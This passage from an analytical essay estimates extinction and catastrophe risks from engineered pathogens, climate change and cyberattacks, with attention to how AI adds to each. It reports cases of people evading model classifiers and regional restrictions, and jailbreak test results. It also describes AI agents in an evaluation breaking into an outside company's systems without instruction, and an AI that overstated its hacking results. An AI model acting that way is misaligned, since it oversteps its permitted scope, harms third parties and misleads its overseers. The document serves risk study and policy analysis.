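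Nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. One might also grow poorly in the wild, because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. Mirror-image antibiotics might treat patients, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells, but the group recommended that nobody create them unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. AI might speed up the research, but the danger comes from the organism, which people could build without AI.

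### Where AI could help an attacker

An attacker has to get through several stages before there is an outbreak. They have to form the intention and stick to it, make a workable plan, get the materials, produce the pathogen in a laboratory and release it. The outbreak then has to outrun the public-health response. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is a product:

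$$P(\text{outbreak}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Each $p$ is the chance of getting through one stage after passing the earlier ones. Making a stage certain to succeed would only double the overall chance of success if that stage already worked half the time, but would multiply it by a hundred if the stage worked one time in a hundred. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it helps with the hardest stages, and biologists disagree about which those are.

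Language models are most obviously useful for planning, reading the literature and working out why an experiment failed. They are less useful for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through laboratory work and can't easily write down. Automation could make this skill less important. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that automated laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training and may allow research without human involvement within a decade.

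A second kind of AI, trained on genetic sequences, can help design viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write complete virus genomes, 16 of which worked. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) stresses that those viruses infect bacteria, not people. A bioengineering researcher takes a middle position in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, arguing that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent a new one from nothing, and that an attacker would still need access to the biology supply chain. If that is right, defences against AI-assisted attacks would look much like defences against pandemics in general.

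AI could also increase the number of attempts. Someone who would have given up after a month of failure might keep going with steady help from an AI assistant. The expected number of outbreaks depends on both how many people try and how often they succeed. An AI system that started a weapons project by itself would be a case of loss of control, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of this happening.

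### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

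The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and doctors use it in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in the laboratory work. They had to work out what each task involved and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

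The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. The AI group mostly did a little better on individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% grew human cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

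Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

This result is evidence against a very large benefit, but the study could have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome, and most expected more from the models.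 Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off at 40%.

The participants' experience fits the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think less of the models, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most did no better than the rest.

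Bad advice was part of the problem. An analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave them wrong information. Better models can correct this fault, though not participants' poor manual skills, so the trial is limited evidence about newer systems. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. On biology problems that can be solved at a computer, however, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported in February 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

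The trial was also easier than a real attempt. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so the 5% to 7% who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project. The participants were novices. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial that measured this.

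### What the developers say about their models

The companies' own assessments of their 2026 models are more worrying than the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

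OpenAI's "High" level in biology is roughly equivalent to CB-1. In June 2025, the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level, according to the technology site Dataconomy. A month later, OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive proof that the product could help a novice that much. Anthropic had already tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. When they made these early decisions, the companies could no longer rule out the danger but had not shown that it existed. OpenAI has since begun testing for skills that would matter more to experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments.

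AI that helps novices with known pathogens would mostly make outbreaks more frequent, and humanity has a long record of surviving such pathogens. A model that crossed CB-2 by helping experts with new pathogens could make the worst outbreaks deadlier. It might therefore add more to the risk of extinction than a model that helped many more people do something simpler.

It is hard for outsiders to check where a model stands relative to the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 judgement, noted that it depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic's earlier wording was about assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists.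 Anthropic calls this a clarification, but to an outsider it looks like a higher threshold.

### Who has been trying to use the models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases. All involved working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, who got around the company's regional restrictions. Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and nearly all of the work also has legitimate uses, such as vaccines and painkillers.

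The models' contribution varied. In a bird flu project, classifiers kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company describes the help as mainly clerical. In the immune-evasion case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifier did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. When Claude refused requests from a platform serving dozens of researchers, the platform sent them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator returned within days.

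The cases show demand from trained people in well-equipped institutions, a group the novice trial did not cover. They also show why one company's safeguards have limited effect. Anthropic does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. The company can see only its own customers, so the cases don't show how common such work is. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

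### Putting a number on it

In a 2025 survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' medians were:

| Scenario | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
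| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought most of the added risk would be removed if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and if the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Some of this is under way. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

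The numbers are rough. The experts gave a slightly lower figure for an AI that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus than for one that does well on a test, though the first sounds much more dangerous. Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 had already matched the top virologists on that test by April 2025, while most participants had expected this after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers would now put the annual risk at 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues put a similar question to a different group later that year, the median was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% once the forecasters had seen the results of the novice trial. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Either the test mattered less than the first group had supposed, or the second group had not fully taken it into account.

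Both surveys count accidents as well as attacks, and both concern epidemics that kill 100,000 people, about one in 83,000 of those alive, which is very far from extinction. If AI raises the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and one such epidemic in 10,000 would kill everyone, then AI adds about 1 in 11,000 to the risk of extinction by 2100. If one in 100 would kill everyone, AI adds nearly 1 percentage point. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the share of epidemics assumed to kill everyone, which is invented here because neither survey covered it.

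## Climate change: how deadly it could become, and what computing adds

Climate change is already under way, whereas nuclear wars and engineered pandemics may never happen. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, and will probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. It is uncertain how much hotter it will get and how many people that could kill.

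### How much warming to expect

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate policies and pledges with the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. These are its recent projections of warming by 2100:

| Edition | Under current policies | If countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

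The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the third from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 edition, blamed the worse outlook on the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and on upward revisions of past emissions. If countries also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in the most ambitious scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. Under current policies, temperatures would keep rising after 2100.

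We would not know the warming even if we knew future emissions exactly. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. Ignoring other gases, the eventual warming is roughly

$$\Delta T = S \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{280}\right)$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity, $C$ is the concentration of CO2 in parts per million, and 280 is the pre-industrial level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, puts $S$ at about 3°C, with at least a two-in-three chance that it lies between 2.5°C and 4°C. At 700 parts per million, that range gives anything from 3.3°C to 5.3°C of eventual warming. The figure for 2100 would be lower, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully.

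High values of $S$ matter most for extinction. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, give an 18% chance that $S$ exceeds 4.5°C. That looks high, since the IPCC's 90% range ends at 5°C. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that the hottest outcomes seemed less likely after the IPCC narrowed its range, but that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks remain very uncertain.

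Some of that uncertainty concerns tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming causes irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and 6–9°C could eventually melt enough of East Antarctica to raise sea level by more than 40 metres. Ice sheets that size take centuries or millennia to melt, so people would have time to move away from the coast. Changes in cloud cover could be much faster. In one simulation, the low clouds that shade parts of the subtropical oceans broke up at roughly 1,200 parts per million of CO2, adding about 8°C of warming. That concentration is nearly three times today's, and the world would approach it this century only if emissions grew enormously.

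### The argument that scientists neglect the worst outcomes

Kemp and colleagues argue that climate scientists have paid too little attention to catastrophe. Text searches of IPCC reports found that warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. The IPCC had published 14 special reports by 2022, none on catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues say the gap exists because the Paris targets drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, scientists fear sounding alarmist, and several hazards are difficult to study at once. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, make the same diagnosis.

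*Climate Endgame* describes several ways in which warming could kill on a large scale. Famine is the best quantified. The yearly chance that the top four maize regions lose more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Such losses would recur, and could raise food prices and lead governments to ban exports. They would still be much smaller than the roughly 90% fall in crop calories modelled for the largest nuclear war. Models of deaths from warming also rarely account for adaptation, such as planting other crops.

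Heat could also make poor and unstable countries harder to govern. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With fairly high emissions and population growth, that number would reach about 2 billion by 2070. Kemp and colleagues mapped these places against an index of state fragility and found a large overlap. They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map shows where these hazards could coincide, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a war or a laboratory leak. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship between climate and conflict complicated.

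The third route is several failures at once. For example, a cyclone might knock out a region's power just before a deadly heatwave, or crop failures might coincide with a financial crisis and an epidemic. Trade links normally help countries through a bad harvest, but they can also spread a crisis. Kemp and colleagues compare this with the crash of 2007–2008, which spread through banks across the world. Warming could also leave humanity less able to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

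None of this estimates how likely extinction is. *Climate Endgame* proposes research, and its strongest numbers are about crop losses and exposure to heat. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population, which is stricter than the usual 10% but still far short of extinction.

### A dispute over plausible futures

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study such outcomes but denied that scientists had neglected them. Scenarios with extremely high emissions, now widely considered implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. The scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat assumes that the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. Burgess and colleagues thought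 a more plausible high-end path would bring 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economists' estimates of the damage at that level range from about 2% to 15% of world output, though most countries would still be much richer than today. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies, as when fear of overpopulation led governments to force people to undergo sterilisation and abortion.

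Kemp, Xu and their *Climate Endgame* colleagues conceded in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that emissions that high look unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could still result if the climate proved more sensitive than expected or if emissions continued for longer. They also distrust the economic models and argue that moderate warming could be catastrophic for a fragile society.

To illustrate, they listed five sources of danger: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each independently had a 99% chance of not ending in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be

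$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.05$$

This calculation assumes that one bad outcome out of five is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions might do limited harm if the climate responded weakly to them, and a fragile society might survive mild impacts. If a catastrophe required at least two of the five bad outcomes, its chance would be about 1 in 1,000, and if it required all five, 1 in 10 billion. The five are linked, since hotter weather can make a society more fragile, so none of these figures is an estimate of the actual risk. Kemp and colleagues are right that moderate warming does not guarantee a moderate outcome, but their 5% is only an arithmetic illustration, and it concerns catastrophe rather than extinction.

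### Whether warming alone could kill everyone

Warming, like nuclear war, could cause extinction only if it left no region able to support a few thousand people. The clearest physical limit is humid heat. When the air is hot and humid enough, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to reach this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11–12°C it would affect the places where most people now live. Even then, Siberia, Canada, Patagonia and high mountains would remain cooler.

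The Earth's past also suggests that people could survive somewhere. Kemp and colleagues note that the IPCC's worst scenarios would bring back the temperatures of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, within two centuries. Mammals, including early primates, lived through that period, and forests grew near the poles. The comparison is imperfect because today's warming is much faster. Kemp and colleagues also point out that climate change contributed to all five major mass extinctions. Unlike people, the species that died out could not store food, build shelters or move crops, but those extinctions are still a reason to take damage to the oceans and ecosystems seriously.

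The speed of a disaster also makes a large difference to human survival. After a nuclear war, harvests could fail before governments could respond. Warming takes decades, so farmers can change crops, people can move, and governments can cut emissions when they see the damage. Closed borders and wars would make these responses harder and might kill enormous numbers of people, but to cause extinction they would have to affect the cooler regions as badly as the hot ones.

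Societal collapse is easier to imagine than extinction, and *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that warming has a real chance of causing it. People could survive such a collapse, and some would probably be far from the worst of it. The evidence therefore supports taking climate-driven collapse seriously while giving extinction from warming alone a very low probability. Most of that probability comes from feedbacks that scientists understand poorly.

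### Low for extinction, high for harm

Climate change can rank near the bottom for extinction risk but near the top for likely harm. The World Health Organization once estimated that it would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat alone. That is about 5 million deaths over the two decades, and they are close to certain. A hazard that kills a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, would need a 0.6% chance of happening in the same period to match that in expected deaths.

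Climate change may affect extinction more as a risk factor than as a direct cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 12%, and leaves survivors with poorer soils and weaker states, so that the chance of a nuclear war causing extinction rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The chance of extinction by nuclear war then rises from 0.01% to 0.024%. Of that increase, 0.01 percentage points come from the survivors' worse position and 0.004 from the extra wars. Kemp and colleagues describe this danger when they write about recovery. Nobody has measured either effect, and a nuclear winter might be slightly milder if it began in a warmer world.

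### The electricity that computers use

Computing contributes to climate change mainly through the electricity it uses. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. AI accounts for much of the projected growth, but the total also includes other services such as email and video streaming.

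The resulting emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity. Assume that each kilowatt-hour causes 450 grams of CO2, which is close to the recent world average:

$$945 \text{ billion kWh} \times 0.45 \text{ kg/kWh} \approx 425 \text{ billion kg} = 0.43 \text{ billion tonnes}$$

UNEP estimates that the world emits about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 every five years, or 40 billion tonnes a year, so data centres would cause about 1.1% of world emissions. The share would be 0.7% if the electricity mix emitted 300 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and 1.4% if it emitted 600 grams. These figures exclude emissions from making the chips and buildings.

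UNEP also estimates that each 200 billion tonnes adds around 0.1°C to peak warming. If data centres emitted 0.43 billion tonnes every year from 2030 to 2100, they would add about 0.015°C. Even ten times as much would add about 0.15°C. That would be a serious climate problem, but would do little to make a moderately hot world uninhabitable.

AI could also reduce emissions, for example by helping grid operators use more wind and solar power or by finding faults in industrial equipment. The IEA estimated that widespread use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, also in 2025, put the possible saving across power, food and transport at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, roughly seven to thirteen times the emissions calculated above. Both figures depend on companies and governments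 adopting the technology widely, which they may not do. Cheaper energy and transport might also lead people to use more of them, and oil companies can use AI to find and extract more oil.

All of this is ordinary use of computers, so it does not count towards the risk from misuse. Misuse could still worsen climate change, for instance through disinformation that delays emission cuts or the deliberate release of strong greenhouse gases. It could also disrupt a government programme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, although no such programme exists today. Kemp and colleagues warn that a sudden interruption would bring abrupt warming, since the particles would have been hiding the effect of the accumulated CO2. A cyberattack might ground the aircraft, but the particles stay up for about a year, so the attackers would have to keep operators from resuming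 flights for many months.

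## Cyberattacks on power, payments and communications

A cyberattack can black out a city without immediately killing anyone. Any deaths would come later, when hospital generators run out of fuel, pumps stop delivering water or lorries stop bringing food. To threaten civilisation, an attack would have to keep such services off across most of the world at once, for longer than people's supplies last, and no cyberattack so far has come close to doing that.

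### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software now known as NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary 2021), traces the attack to a small Ukrainian firm whose tax program about 80% of the country's businesses used. The attackers hid their code in the program's updates. Once inside a company, the software spread between computers by itself. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not bring back the data.

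In Ukraine, NotPetya hit hospitals, power companies, airports, banks, cash machines and card payments, according to Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya*. At the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant, staff went back to measuring radiation by hand. The software also reached the worldwide networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost the use of 17 of its 76 ports. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

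A few days after the NotPetya attack, employees at Maersk's affected ports were keeping paper records and taking orders over WhatsApp. Up to 600 people at a time worked on the rebuild. They restored 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. They needed data that Maersk kept on about 150 servers, and NotPetya had destroyed every copy but one. That copy survived by luck in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* reports that staff at FedEx's TNT Express were still doing some of their work by hand a month after the attack.

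Nobody has confirmed a death from NotPetya. It wiped computers but left cranes, ships, generators and pumps intact, and the people who knew how to run them could improvise. Attacks on hospitals are more dangerous. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, killed 42 to 67 elderly hospital patients in the United States between 2016 and 2021.

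### What an attack on civilisation would need

An attacker would first have to disable many systems at the same time. Power companies use different equipment and set it up in different ways, so a method that works on one may fail on the next. Suppose the world had 50 separate power systems, and an attacker had a 90% chance of keeping any one of them down for a year. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of keeping all 50 down would be

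$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 1 in 200. The weak point of this argument is shared software, because one flaw can then affect everybody. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. That was an accident, and it affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but it shows how far a single supplier's mistake can reach.

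The attack would also have to break machinery, since engineers can reload software from backups. Malware can do this, as Stuxnet did around 2010 when it wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Large transformers are the main worry for electricity grids, because manufacturers build many of them to order and delivery can take two years or more. The attacks that have cut off power did much less damage. In December 2015, hackers blacked out about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. Companies with newer, more automated networks and fewer field staff might find that harder.

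Finally, the outage would have to outlast stocks of food, water and fuel. Many hospitals keep a few days of generator fuel, and a city's water towers may hold about a day's supply. Global stocks are much larger, with enough cereals to feed current consumption for about four months, and most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of imports. Survival would therefore depend on whether people could still move food and fuel to where they were needed.

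Payments and communications are easier to replace than power. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. People kept trading by accepting one another's cheques, often because a shopkeeper or publican knew the writer. Strangers in a large city might be less trusting, and the Irish knew their balances were safe. In December 2023, hackers disabled Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Most services were back within about a week, despite the war, and other networks kept running.

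States have still prepared for such attacks. US agencies said in 2024 that Chinese government hackers had been inside some American power, water and communications networks for years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a war. Such an attack would probably target one country or alliance, whereas extinction would require an attack on everyone, including the attacker's own people. The NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia, spread to the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, as Fortune (2018) reported. Russia denied responsibility.

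### How many people a long blackout could kill

| Event or scenario | People affected | Longest outage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in the US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | about 4 days in parts of the US | about 90 in New York City |
| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | about 11 months | 2,975, from all effects of the storm |
| Lloyd's cyberattack scenario, 2015 | 93 million | several weeks | higher death rates, no total |
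| US electromagnetic pulse commission's chairman, 2008 | whole United States | about a year | about 90% of the population |

The best evidence on what happens when power stays off for months comes from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath had caused 2,975 deaths by the end of February 2018, or about 1 in 1,100 of the island's people. That figure includes deaths that had nothing to do with electricity. But Puerto Rico also received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, which would be impossible in a worldwide blackout.

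Lloyd's, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. Power returns within a day in some areas but takes weeks in others. The cost ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and used it to show insurers how large their losses could be.

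There is little evidence for the widely quoted estimate that an electromagnetic pulse could lead to the deaths of 90% of Americans within a year. Such a pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, and it could damage electronics across a continent. At a hearing in 2008, a congressman asked William Graham, chairman of the US commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, about a novel that depicts this death toll. Graham said it was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could support perhaps 30 million people as a rural economy, but acknowledged that there was no experience of losing infrastructure on that scale. His estimate makes little allowance for repairs or foreign aid. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded that a pulse would be more likely to cause regional blackouts than a national one.

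If 90% of today's Americans died, about 34 million would survive, nearly 7,000 times the 5,000-survivor threshold. Elsewhere, about 730 million people already live without electricity. Many of them grow much of their own food, so a blackout would hurt them mainly through lost imports, fertiliser and medicine. A year-long global outage could plausibly bring down civilisation and kill a large share of humanity, but it is much harder to see how it would kill the people who depend least on the grid.

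### What AI has changed

AI has made it cheaper and faster to break into computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The hackers had to check all of the AI's output because it exaggerated the results, listing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery.

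The operators of that campaign were professionals seeking information. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and a lone activist working in the same way. One criminal group claimed it could control the current in car chargers that an energy company had installed in customers' homes. Anthropic presents this only as the group's claim.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures such skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help.

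| Cyber range | Model | Date of result | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | newer version of the same model | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems | newer version of the same model | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
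| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first success on Cooling Tower, the simulation closest to an attack on physical infrastructure. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, with the newest models ahead of that trend.

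Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run by the newer model took 15 hours and cost $168.

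The test still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

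Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate software to catch requests the model does not refuse.

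These skills have also worked outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a loss of control rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that in such incidents people had asked the AI only to complete an evaluation.

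In late 2026 Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Commission also reported AI-assisted attacks against government. Canada took an export-permit system offline and restored it within days, and the Commission had most of its affected applications running again about four weeks after detecting the attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous AI attacks on critical infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

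Nearly all of this evidence is about breaking into systems. AISI's ranges did not test whether a model could keep a power station out of action while engineers tried to repair it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* notes that attacks on power, water and banks could cost lives without ending humanity, and that some experts find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched.

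### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

AI companies argue that models that help attackers also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws first. There is some evidence for this. In two weeks, AISI used several leading models to find and fix faults in its own research platform, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Companies can also give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models to trusted security teams, as OpenAI has done with Astra's most advanced cyber skills.

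The head start may be short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks in 2025. AISI later found a smaller gap, but its comparison did not include the big improvements that began in April 2026.

Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw that the malware exploited, but millions of computers still lacked it. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours. A software company might manage that, but a small water utility with decades-old equipment probably can't, because installing a fix may mean stopping the pumps. Attackers can also adapt quickly. Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies who used AI to rewrite their malware automatically whenever security products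 detected it. AI probably favours attackers against poorly maintained systems, at least for the next few years, but it may favour defenders in well-staffed organisations.

An advantage in breaking into systems does not necessarily help attackers cause a collapse, because defenders can fail thousands of times and still prevent one if they restore enough power and transport before supplies run out. They can disconnect machines, switch to manual control and ask for help from regions that the attack missed. An attacker who wants a permanent outage has to defeat these efforts for months while most of the world tries to stop the attack.

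### From costly attacks to extinction

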